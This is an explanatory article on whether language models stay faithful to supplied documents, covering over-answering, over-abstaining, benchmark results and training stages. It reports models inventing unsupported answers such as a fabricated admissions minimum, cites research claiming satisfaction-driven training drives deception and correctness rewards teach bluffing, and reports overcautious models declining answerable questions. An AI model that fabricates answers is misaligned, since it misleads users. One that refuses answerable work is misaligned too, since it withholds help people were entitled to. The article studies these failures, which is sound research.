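# Helpfulness training and faithfulness to supplied context in language models

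## What a model is expected to do with supplied documents

Language models often answer questions from documents in the prompt, such as a company's help pages or a university's admissions rules. These documents are called the supplied context, and a response is faithful if it contains only what they support. When the documents lack the answer, a faithful model has to tell the user so, but many models answer anyway. One suspected cause is the part of training that makes models helpful and pleasing to users. In this part, people or judge models compare responses, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer.

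### An admissions question with a gap

A student asks a university's admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score they need, and whether a 70% average is good enough. The assistant's material covers the first two questions but not grades. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, used this case in a small test of two models. The models mostly filled such gaps until Mohammadi added one sentence instructing them to stay within the material.

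Suppose the material states that the degree qualifies and that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but omits the university's actual minimum average of 65%. The assistant might reply in four ways.

| Reply | Degree and test | The 70% average | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on the gap | The degree qualifies; most programmes require 6.5 | The material gives no minimum average | Yes | Yes |
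| Invents a figure | Same | The minimum is 75%, so 70% falls short | No | No |
| Uses its own knowledge | Same | The minimum is 65%, so 70% is enough | No | Yes |
| Adds to a covered part | Same, plus "test scores stay valid for two years" | The material gives no minimum average | No | Only if the two-year rule is true |

The invented 75% could stop a qualified student from applying. Mohammadi considers replies like the one with the two-year rule worse for the reader, though the rule looks milder, because the correct parts make the addition more believable and the reader cannot tell which sentence came from the source. An assistant can also add to the source without inventing a new fact, for example by dropping the word "most" and giving 6.5 as the score for every programme, which makes the claim stronger than the original.

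In many products, software finds the documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Aalto University's *Reference texts and retrieval augmented generation* describes the steps. The system searches a store of documents for passages that match the user's question, either by keyword or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It adds the passages it finds to the prompt, often with an instruction to answer from them, and the model writes its reply from the question and the passages. The gap about grades could therefore exist because nobody put the rule in the store or because the search missed the right page, and the prompt would look the same in both cases.

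Developers sometimes state what they expect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests wording that tells the model never to fabricate exact figures when it is uncertain. For legal, financial and other sensitive work, it adds a self-check in which the model scans its answer for numbers that aren't grounded in the context. The 75% figure would violate the instruction against fabrication and fail the self-check.

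### When the context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is a plausible answer A′ to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. A′ does not have to be true. If the university's page gives an outdated test score of 6.0, the context is still sufficient for that part of the question, and an assistant that replies "6.0" is faithful to the context but wrong. Joren, Zhang and colleagues left truth out of the definition because a working system has to judge sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

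They count context as insufficient if it covers only part of what the question needs, so they would label the student's whole question as having insufficient context. Mohammadi labels each part separately, which is better for this example because an assistant that abstained on everything would withhold two answers the student could have had.

A model may still have to make inferences when the supplied context is sufficient. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a document saying that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish that Bob was born there. The context becomes sufficient if the documents add that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. In a less clear case of theirs, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille does,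 but only for a reader who knows some geography. So even a faithful model uses its own knowledge (what it learned in training, which papers call parametric knowledge) to interpret the documents. It must not take the answer itself from that knowledge, though the line between the two uses is not always clear.

A model can go wrong in two directions. Over-answering means answering although the context is insufficient, and over-abstaining means declining although it is sufficient. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, measure both on the same questions. They pair each question with a sufficient context and with a minimally altered version that lacks the key information, then sort every response as correct, wrong or an abstention:

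over-answering = P(correct or wrong answer, given insufficient context)

over-abstaining = P(abstention, given sufficient context)

Neither the over-answering rate nor the over-abstaining rate means much alone. An assistant that replies "I don't know" to everything has an over-answering rate of 0 but an over-abstaining rate of 1.

The invented 75% and the true 65% both count as over-answering. To pick out the true one, Zhang and colleagues also report "leakage", the probability of a correct answer given insufficient context, as a sign that the model is using its own knowledge. This sign is imperfect because a model can also guess correctly. Whether 70% is enough is a yes-or-no question, so a model that doesn't know the rule has an even chance of getting it right. Joren and colleagues list yes-or-no questions among the reasons models give correct answers from insufficient context.

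### Why a true answer can be unfaithful

Factuality is agreement with the world, whereas faithfulness is agreement with the supplied context. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, the statement "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful if the passage says that water has a smell. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treated the source document as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. The survey follows those who keep them separate, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness.

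The 2022 survey took its distinction from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied systems that compress a BBC article into one sentence. One system added the year 2016 to a summary about a London mayoral election, although the article never gave the year. The year was right, and they called such correct additions factual hallucinations.

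Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether factual hallucinations are a problem, but they were willing to accept background knowledge in a summary if it made the summary better and kept it factual. Joren and colleagues also let a model use its own knowledge. Their ideal model answers correctly when the context and that knowledge are together enough, and abstains otherwise. The 65% reply is a good one by that standard.

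One reason for strictness is that the student cannot tell the 65% reply from the 75% reply, since both are confident and specific and neither has a source behind it. Mohammadi counts an added claim as an error even when it is true, because a figure from training may be out of date or wrong for the particular user. Maynez and colleagues are more tolerant, but their own results favor strictness, since over 90% of the information their systems added from outside the article was wrong. That percentage does not carry over to current models, which are far stronger. Strictness also helps in studying the effects of training. A reward for answering could encourage both true and false additions, and counting only the false ones would then understate its effect.

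### Abstaining is not a safety refusal

Abstaining means declining to answer because the information is missing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention more broadly as any refusal to answer, including one made to avoid harm. It also recognises partial abstention, as when a model disclaims an answer and then offers one. Mohammadi, however, counts a hedged answer such as "the material doesn't say, but 70% is usually fine" as a claim.

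The two reasons for declining are easy to separate in the admissions case. A page stating the minimum average would remove the assistant's reason to abstain, but it would change nothing if the assistant had declined because it treated advice to applicants as too risky. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies refusals by this difference, with missing information in one branch and grounds such as legality, privacy and hazardous information in others. OpenAI's published rules for its models (2025) also separate the two, reserving refusal for specific categories of instruction and listing expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes.

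The two kinds of refusal may be less separate inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared their internal representations in open-weight models and found a shared commitment to declining, which the model then specifies differently for each type. Training against one type might therefore weaken the other. The overlap is also a reason to score them separately, as Mohammadi does, since otherwise a model that refuses more would look more careful about its sources.

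### What each stage of training rewards

A model goes through several stages of training before people use it, and each stage rewards something different. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. It trains the model to predict the next token of existing text. The model gets most of its own knowledge from this stage, but a pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany.

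Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective from pretraining but trains the model on example requests and responses. The objective rewards the model for reproducing the responses token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind the classic 2022 recipe, used about 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, and the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million.

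Preference training works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods reward responses for being preferred, and Lambert stresses that preference is at best a proxy for what developers want.

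Training on correctness rewards usually comes last. The model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or coding, and an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Training recipes for reasoning models vary. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through instruction tuning, DPO and correctness rewards in that order, while DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, mixed correctness rewards with preference rewards in its final stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, observes that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training. If a finished model over-answers, comparing it with its pretrained version cannot show which stage was responsible. Identifying the stage requires either checkpoints saved between stages, which Ettinger and colleagues release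 and most leading companies do not, or an experiment that varies only one stage.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis under test is that a system whose training rewards user satisfaction learns that answering pays better than abstaining. The usual objective of RLHF makes this precise. Training maximises the expected score from the reward model, minus a coefficient β times the model's divergence from its starting point. If training reached the exact optimum, then for any two responses to the same prompt

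odds after training = odds before training × exp((score of answer − score of abstention) / β)

where the odds are those of the answer against the abstention. Suppose the admissions assistant starts out four times as likely to admit the gap as to state "75%", and the reward model scores the invented figure higher by 2β. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, and the assistant is now nearly twice as likely to invent the figure as to admit the gap. If the reward model preferred the admission, the same arithmetic would make the assistant abstain more.

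So the hypothesis holds only if raters and reward models score an unsupported answer above an honest admission, and if real training, which never reaches the exact optimum, still moves models in the predicted direction. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) state a version of the hypothesis in stronger language, writing that fine-tuning for immediate user satisfaction "drives deception". By deception they mean that a model makes a positive claim when the truth is unknown to it or unfavourable. The student's missing grade rule is an example of the unknown case.

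Two other parts of training could produce the same behaviour without teaching the model to please users. Instruction-tuning data could do so if its examples teach the model that an answer follows every question. Correctness rewards could also do so, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when they teach a model to bluff. All three explanations predict that the finished model over-answers, but they predict that the habit appears or grows at different stages of training. Researchers also disagree about whether to class over-answering as a fault of the training objective or as a failure to follow instructions.

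## How often models answer when the documents do not

All three suspected causes should make a finished model too ready to answer. This tendency is difficult to measure because the questions that a set of documents fails to answer are often harder than the ones it does answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the context for each question in existing question sets as sufficient or insufficient, then compared responses across the two groups. The labels matched human judgement in 93% of 115 test cases, but the groups contained different questions. Documents are more likely to lack one of four linked facts than a single date, and a question that depends on four facts is also easier to get wrong. A higher error rate in the insufficient group could therefore come from the missing facts or from the harder questions.

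### Asking the same question twice

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with their paired contexts. One question is in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage includes the phrase "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient passage omits "in Massachusetts in 1852" and is otherwise the same. A faithful model has to answer with the first passage and abstain with the second. Because the question is the same both times, its difficulty can't explain a failure to switch.

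Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PFaithBench, contains 3,344 such pairs. In 1,000 of them, the answer depends on facts from several passages, and the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the key fact, and two postgraduate students checked the rewrites and rejected more than a fifth of them. Without that check, the benchmark would have penalised models for answering questions that the passage still answered. In 791 pairs, the sufficient passage contradicts the real world, so a model that relies on its memory will get the answer wrong.

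### Scoring ten pairs

A judge model sorts the responses. Besides over-answering, over-abstaining and leakage (correct answers despite insufficient context), Zhang and colleagues report a joint score, which counts a pair only if the model does the right thing both times:

joint score = P(correct answer with the sufficient context and abstention with the insufficient one)

Suppose the admissions assistant faces ten pairs of questions, with these results:

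| Number of pairs | Sufficient context | Insufficient context | Adds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | Abstains | Joint score |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Over-answering |
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Over-answering and leakage |
| 1 | Wrong | Abstains | None of the four |
| 2 | Abstains | Abstains | Over-abstaining |

The assistant answers in 3 of the 10 cases where the context is insufficient (30%) and abstains in 2 of the 10 where it is sufficient (20%). Its leakage is 10% and its joint score is 40%.

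The assistant looks better when the two kinds of context are scored separately. It answers correctly on 7 of the 10 sufficient contexts and abstains on 7 of the 10 insufficient ones. With two scores of 70%, the joint score can be anywhere from 40%, if the failures all fall on different questions, to 70%, if they all fall on the same ones. A real model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed a similar gap, scoring about 71% on each half of PFaithBench but getting both halves right on only 50% of the pairs.

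The joint score is also low for models that ignore the context. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 0. A model that abstains at random with probability p, whatever the context, can score at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

### Models told not to guess

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the newest from April 2026. They ran 12 of these both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, for a total of 39 configurations. They prompted every model to answer only from the context, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. The judge counted a response as an answer if it gave a disclaimer and then answered anyway, but not if a guess appeared only in the reasoning before a final "I don't know".

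Even with that prompt, the 39 model configurations over-answered on an average of about 39% of the insufficient contexts and over-abstained on about 11% of the sufficient ones. Zhang and colleagues write that 35 of the 39 lean towards over-answering, but the averages in their results table give 34. The exceptions are Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-8B without thinking, and both Olmo models. Phi-3-mini and the larger Olmo model are better described as balanced, because their two error rates are less than two points apart.

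The averages hide a wide range, from 12% over-answering for Olmo-3-7B to 85% for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking. These rows from PFaithBench show how differently models can fail:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstaining | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
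| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking off | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |

Olmo-3-7B has the lowest over-answering rate, but it achieves this by declining almost half of the questions it could have answered. Its joint score is about the same as Qwen3.6-27B's with thinking, which instead answers too often when the documents don't contain the answer. The model with the best joint score, 64.4%, still mishandled more than a third of the pairs.

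Turning on thinking mode raised over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested with it both on and off, often by 20 points or more. The exceptions were Qwen3.5-2B, whose rate almost stayed the same, and Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate nearly halved. The 9B result is odd because the rate rose sharply for the 4B and 27B models in the same series. The prompt asked every model to explain its reasoning step by step even with thinking mode off, so the results don't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

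The type of gap also mattered. Gemma-4-31B answered 39% of the questions that had lost one of several necessary passages, compared with 16% to 20% in the other three sets. A likely reason is that the remaining passages still contain a plausible answer. For example, the university's documents might list a minimum average for each department but lack the page saying which department runs the student's course. Picking one of the listed minimums is an easier mistake for the assistant to make than inventing a number.

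### Remembered answers and invented ones

A model that answers without support from the documents may be recalling a fact or making one up. Zhang and colleagues link over-answering to recall. Every model they tested showed some leakage, and in most model families the larger models, which tend to store more facts, showed more.

Their figures suggest that recall explains only some of the unsupported answers. Dividing leakage by over-answering gives the share of unsupported answers that were correct, which ranges from 15% to 41% across the model families. The true share is somewhat higher because, in the pairs built on passages that contradict the real world, the judge accepts only the fictional answer. A model that recalls the real fact is marked wrong and adds nothing to leakage. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, though.

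The results with thinking enabled are harder to explain by recall. In the Qwen3.5 series, thinking raised average over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6% while leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9%, meaning the models gave more unsupported answers and fewer of them matched the reference. If thinking mainly helped the models recall what they already knew, leakage should have risen.

Unsupported answers do less harm when they are correct. A model that answered from memory and was usually right would be unfaithful to the documents but often useful, and Joren and colleagues accept correct answers from a model's own knowledge. Most of the unsupported answers here are wrong, so they fail that more tolerant standard too.

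### From test rates to errors in use

Exactly half of the contexts in PFaithBench are insufficient. A product's mix of errors will also depend on how often its search finds the right page.

Suppose the admissions assistant runs on Gemma-4-31B, behaves as it did in the test, and gets sufficient context for 90 questions out of 100. It would over-answer on about 2 of the other 10 questions, and it would needlessly abstain on about 7 of the 90. So a model that "leans towards over-answering" would make more mistakes of the cautious kind. The two kinds of error become equally common when about a quarter of the questions lack an answer in the documents:

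share of insufficient contexts = 7.5 / (7.5 + 23.0) ≈ 25%

Joren and colleagues found that the supplied context was insufficient for about 23% of questions in the FreshQA dataset, which comes with hand-picked web pages, and for 55% in Musique, whose questions require several linked facts.

Counting errors doesn't settle which kind is worse. An invented minimum average might stop the student from applying, whereas a needless "I don't know" might only mean they have to email the admissions office. The calculation does show that a product can have a high over-answering rate even if unsupported answers aren't most of its mistakes.

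### Commercial models in 2024

PFaithBench does not include commercial models, and the evidence on them is older. Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of their 115 human-labelled questions, 52 had insufficient context, and the models answered 27% to 50% of these instead of abstaining. With so few questions, one response changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

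When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered half of the questions and gave wrong answers to 40% of all the questions. GPT-4o answered 38%, with 23% correct and 15% wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 27% and got 19% wrong. Flash therefore ranks above GPT-4o on a strict test of faithfulness, which counts any answer as a failure, but below it if only wrong answers are penalised.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given documents. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. They suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents did answer many of the questions, but the overall rates don't show how much of it came from misplaced confidence.

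A larger test from the same period gives similar figures. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, took about 2,400 questions from ten datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite the contexts to remove the answers. They told 18 models to use only the context and to reply "unknown" if it lacked the information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied "unknown" 62% of the time and GPT-4o 60%, the two highest rates. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium did so 7% of the time, although it had answered 76% of the questions correctly with the original contexts.

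Phi-3-medium scored only 7% partly because of its wording, since only responses containing the word "unknown" counted. When Ming and colleagues also accepted phrases such as "no information" and "unclear", the figure rose to 25%. Their wider list includes the bare word "not", which could count some real answers as abstentions, so the actual rate may lie between the two. The best models almost always used the requested word, and their scores barely changed.

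The source of the questions made a much bigger difference. With the same instruction for both datasets, GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown" to 81% of the questions from HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia passages, but to only 18% of those from SearchQA, which uses search-engine results. An average over ten datasets therefore depends partly on which datasets the researchers chose.

### When refusing is one of the options

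Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later found some of the same models to be far more cautious. Their paper, *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models, the newest from 2025, including Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers started with questions that leading models could answer, then damaged the question or its context in one of six ways, such as removing a key fact, adding a contradiction or making the question ambiguous. Some of the damage was deliberately mild, and in those cases the model was still supposed to answer. One version of the test had a single document per question and another had ten passages.

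No model exceeded 50% "refusal accuracy" on the version with ten passages. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 73.0% with a single document to 36.1% with ten passages. A refusal counted as accurate only if the model also gave the right reason for it, so the remainder includes refusals for the wrong reason as well as answers. One type of damaged question asked for more than the document could support, such as a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries. With a single document, models answered about 6% of these questions. They declined most of them, but put 82% down to missing information, which counted as a failure.

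For cases where information really was missing, Muhamed and colleagues report how often models answered anyway:

| | Single document | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answered although information was missing | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Declined although the question was answerable | 34.3% | 45.9% |

The jump from 11.5% to 56.9% suggests that missing information is much harder for models to detect across many passages, which is the usual situation in retrieval-augmented generation. However, the two versions also used different questions, and it is harder to remove a fact completely from ten passages than from one. A human expert checked 30 missing-information cases from each version and rejected 4 with ten passages and 2 with a single document. Flaws at that rate could explain only a small part of the 45-point increase.

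In the bottom row, models declined more than a third of the answerable questions even with one document, a far higher rate than most models showed in PFaithBench. These questions contained mild damage, which gave cautious models a reason to decline.

GPT-4o's results vary widely with the test. It answered 38% of the questions with insufficient context in the small set from Joren and colleagues, and it failed to reply "unknown" about 40% of the time in FaithEval. In the single-document version of RefusalBench, it missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made across all six types of damage, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. One probable reason it refused so often is that the prompt offered a set of labelled refusal codes as an alternative to answering. Models may well refuse more often when given such options than when they have to say unprompted that they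 cannot answer.

The effect of reasoning also varied from test to test. Ming and colleagues found that asking models to explain their answers step by step made them better at recognising unanswerable questions, with the leading model reaching 72%. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra thinking, which improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. In PFaithBench, thinking usually made over-answering worse. These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different models and different kinds of reasoning, but they show that more reasoning doesn't consistently make models more or less faithful.

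### Why the rates do not identify a cause

Across these tests, models often answer when the documents don't support an answer, even if the prompt tells them not to. How often a model does this depends heavily on the questions, the prompt and the number of passages. The tendency is common enough to need explaining but not universal, and any explanation must also account for models that abstain too much.

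Comparing finished models can't provide that explanation. Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3.6-27B differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, any of which could cause the gap between them. Even closely related models differ widely in PFaithBench, where Llama-3.1-8B over-answered on 49% of insufficient contexts and Llama-3.2-3B on 23%. The cleanest comparison in that test is between the same Qwen model with thinking on and off, but this changes a runtime setting rather than the model's training.

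Zhang and colleagues suggest that correctness rewards may be the cause, since training with them often treats an appropriate abstention as a wrong answer. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit the other two suspected causes.

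## Instruction tuning on examples that come without documents

Instruction tuning is a suspected cause of unfaithfulness to supplied context because its examples may teach a model to answer every question. Most of them pair a request with a full answer, and few include a document. A typical example might ask what grade average a master's programme requires and reply with a confident paragraph. Since the prompt contains no source, the model has to get the facts from its own knowledge.

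The training objective shows why documents matter. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, write it out for both kinds of example. For an instruction i, a response made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and a document c, training minimises

without a document: −Σ log P(tₖ | i, earlier tokens of the response)

with a document: −Σ log P(tₖ | i, c, earlier tokens of the response)

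If a training example has no document, the model can make the right token more likely only by storing the fact or by getting better at guessing. If the example has a document, the model can also learn to look the fact up in it. The objective doesn't favour abstaining in either case unless the example responses include abstentions.

### How many examples depend on the prompt

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) estimated how often the responses in three popular datasets rely on what the user supplied. They ran a tuned model over each example and measured how much of its attention went to the user's text while it processed the response. With a cut-off of 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. These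 shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and WizardLM's falls from 34% at 0.5 to 6% at 0.8.

Before training their own models, Wang and colleagues also deleted refusals from ShareGPT and WizardLM so that the models would not refuse too often. Such a filter may delete honest abstentions along with safety refusals, which would leave the model with even fewer examples of declining to answer.

### Document tasks first, then chat

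In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how training on chat data affects a model that already uses supplied documents well. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages. They then trained the best checkpoint on about 257,000 chat examples, after removing any that came with a document.

GPT-4 rated the helpfulness, depth, creativity and similar qualities of the model's replies to open-ended requests. Wu and colleagues call this rating "instruction following", but it measures the quality of open-ended responses. To score faithfulness on abstractive tasks, where the model writes its own sentences, they used a smaller model to check whether the passage implied each sentence. On extractive tasks, where the model is supposed to copy a phrase from the passage, they checked whether the phrase appeared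 there.

The chat training raised response quality from 0.30 to 0.74 but cut faithfulness on the abstractive tasks from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness on the extractive tasks fell much less. Overlap with the reference answers on the abstractive tasks hardly changed, going from 0.34 to 0.32, so the model could still do these tasks but was adding more content of its own.

Some of the additions were harmless. One passage explained how to draw a spider's web. Before the chat training, the model summarised it by repeating two of the steps. Afterwards it called the tutorial "a great way to practice your drawing skills", which isn't in the passage. The faithfulness score penalises chatty remarks as well as invented facts, so the drop to 0.55 doesn't measure how many false claims the model made.

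The chat responses were also much longer, averaging 305 tokens against 6 to 76 in the document datasets, and longer answers have more room for unsupported material. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers no longer than the reference and answers that exceeded it by more than 100 tokens. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, but more among the longer answers, so length explains only part of the loss.

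A reverse experiment started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on ShareGPT. Training it on document tasks raised abstractive faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.82 but lowered response quality by 37.9%. Asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote about a fluffy creature waddling after its mother, while the retrained model gave a dictionary definition. Length mattered here too, since in a separate check quality fell by 36.8% across all the sampled replies but by 22.0% among those that stayed about the same length.

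Because LLaMA was trained in two stages, it is unclear whether the chat data taught it to add information not in the document or let it forget the document tasks. Mixing the two kinds of data in one stage avoided most of the conflict, and Vicuna trained this way scored 0.80 for abstractive faithfulness and 0.75 for quality. RESET, another round of training on the model's own highest-scoring responses, improved faithfulness further. A model can therefore do well on both faithfulness and quality if its training still includes document tasks.

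### Sufficient contexts and a broken instruction

Wu and colleagues kept only questions whose passages contained the answer, so abstaining was never the right response. Their results measure unsupported additions, like the admissions assistant's claim that test scores stay valid for two years. They don't show that chat training would make the assistant invent a 75% minimum when the documents give none.

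The prompts also included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages. After chat training, the model became less faithful and so broke this instruction more often, even though its "instruction following" score more than doubled. These results are compatible because GPT-4 gave that score on different requests, using criteria that did not include staying within a source. It is unclear whether the model ever understood the instruction, because the same sentence appeared throughout its document training. It may just have learned to stay close to the text on those tasks and then lost that tendency.

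This training didn't use a reward model, so a model can lose faithfulness without being optimised for user satisfaction. But preferences could still have entered through the data. The ShareGPT responses came from ChatGPT, which had gone through preference training, and LLaMA may have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits by imitating them. For another of the chat datasets, Wu and colleagues kept only responses with an average human rating above 0.5.

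### The same examples with and without documents

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of tuning with documents more cleanly. They tuned two copies of each base model on the same 29,000 examples, adding relevant passages for one copy and leaving them out for the other. They then gave both copies documents and tested them on eleven question sets, including NQ-Conflict, whose passages contradict what the model learned in training.

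| Base model | Average, tuned without documents | Average, tuned with documents | NQ-Conflict, tuned without | NQ-Conflict, tuned with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The gains were largest when the passage contradicted the model's memory. But Qwen's score fell from 60.0 to 54.2 on HotpotQA, where answers depend on several linked facts.

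Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the text received the most attention as each copy generated each token. The copy tuned without documents attended most to the supplied context for 23.6% of tokens and to its own earlier output for 51.1%. The copy tuned with documents attended most to the context for 60.6%. The researchers also compared each copy's internal states with and without a passage in the prompt. Adding a passage changed these states much less in the copy tuned without documents, with an average similarity of 0.83 compared with 0.55 for the other copy.

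The copy tuned with documents relied less on its own knowledge, and it did worse than the copy tuned without them when the researchers removed the documents at test time. To see why, they repeated the tuning with false facts. Models tuned without documents memorised more of the false facts and forgot more of the true ones they had known than models tuned with supporting passages, presumably because the latter could read the new "facts" instead of storing them.

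Including documents in the training examples is not enough. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to predict the passages as well as the responses, its average fell to 55.9, below that of the copy trained without passages. They suspect that this objective makes the model memorise passages instead of learning to use them.

These results concern the use of relevant, reliable documents. On most of the question sets, a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, regardless of its other content, and no test required the model to abstain. Stronger reliance on documents could be harmful when the context is insufficient. The advantage of tuning with documents narrowed as the researchers supplied more passages, up to 20, and they suggest that a model that relies more on its context is easier to mislead with irrelevant material. An admissions assistant tuned with documents might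 be more likely to answer with another department's minimum average.

### When the model already knows the answer

Adding documents to the training data may also fail if the model doesn't need them. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tracked models during instruction tuning by giving them passages that contradicted known facts. The models' reliance on the passages first rose and then fell. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy on questions about fictional world events rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then gradually declined.

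A shortage of documents doesn't fully explain the decline, because it also happened when every training example included a document. Goyal and colleagues trained only on the Alpaca examples that include an input context, about 30% of the dataset, and reliance on context still fell. It also fell when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. The decline almost disappeared once they removed the quarter of examples whose responses the model could predict most easily without the passage.

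One of their examples asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career. The model can answer from the overview or from memory. Early in training, the largest errors come from examples that can't be answered from memory, so training pushes the model towards the context. Once those errors shrink, examples like the Messi question dominate, and relying on memory reduces the remaining error. Goyal and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer model, using the quantity

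M = P(answer in the context) / [P(answer in the context) + P(remembered answer)]

M rises after the first training step and falls after the second. Adding a known fact without any context also provably strengthens the pull towards memory and leaves the pull towards the context unchanged. Examples without documents therefore make the problem worse, but documents that repeat what the model already knows can cause it too.

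Tuned models seem to lose the habit of using supplied text more than the ability to use it. Wang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. Most tuned models did worse than their pretrained versions, but they regained much of the lost performance when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

### Tuned models that abstained more

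None of these studies tested abstaining. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) did, in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, and their results point in the opposite direction. They gave six models questions from three scientific datasets and one general one, then removed the passages. They concluded that instruction-tuned models abstain more readily. Their evidence is mainly a comparison of two 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 chat and Vicuna, and they describe Vicuna as having more instruction tuning.

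The table shows how often the two models abstained on questions that the original passage could answer. Abstaining on these questions is over-abstaining when the model is given the passage, but it is usually right when the model isn't. The exceptions are questions that the model could answer from general knowledge.

| Dataset | Llama 2 chat, with passage | Llama 2 chat, without | Vicuna, with passage | Vicuna, without |
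|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 (general) | 44.7% | 59.5% | 21.1% | 49.4% |
| PubMedQA | 37.3% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 88.5% |
| BioASQ | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| QASPER | 3.1% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 68.2% |

Removing the passage increased Vicuna's abstentions more than Llama 2 chat's on all four datasets. But Vicuna also abstained on most of the PubMedQA questions it could have answered, so part of its caution was indiscriminate. SQuAD2 also includes questions altered so that the passage no longer answers them, which are the closest match to an insufficient context. Llama 2 chat abstained on 82.0% of these questions and Vicuna on 64.9%.

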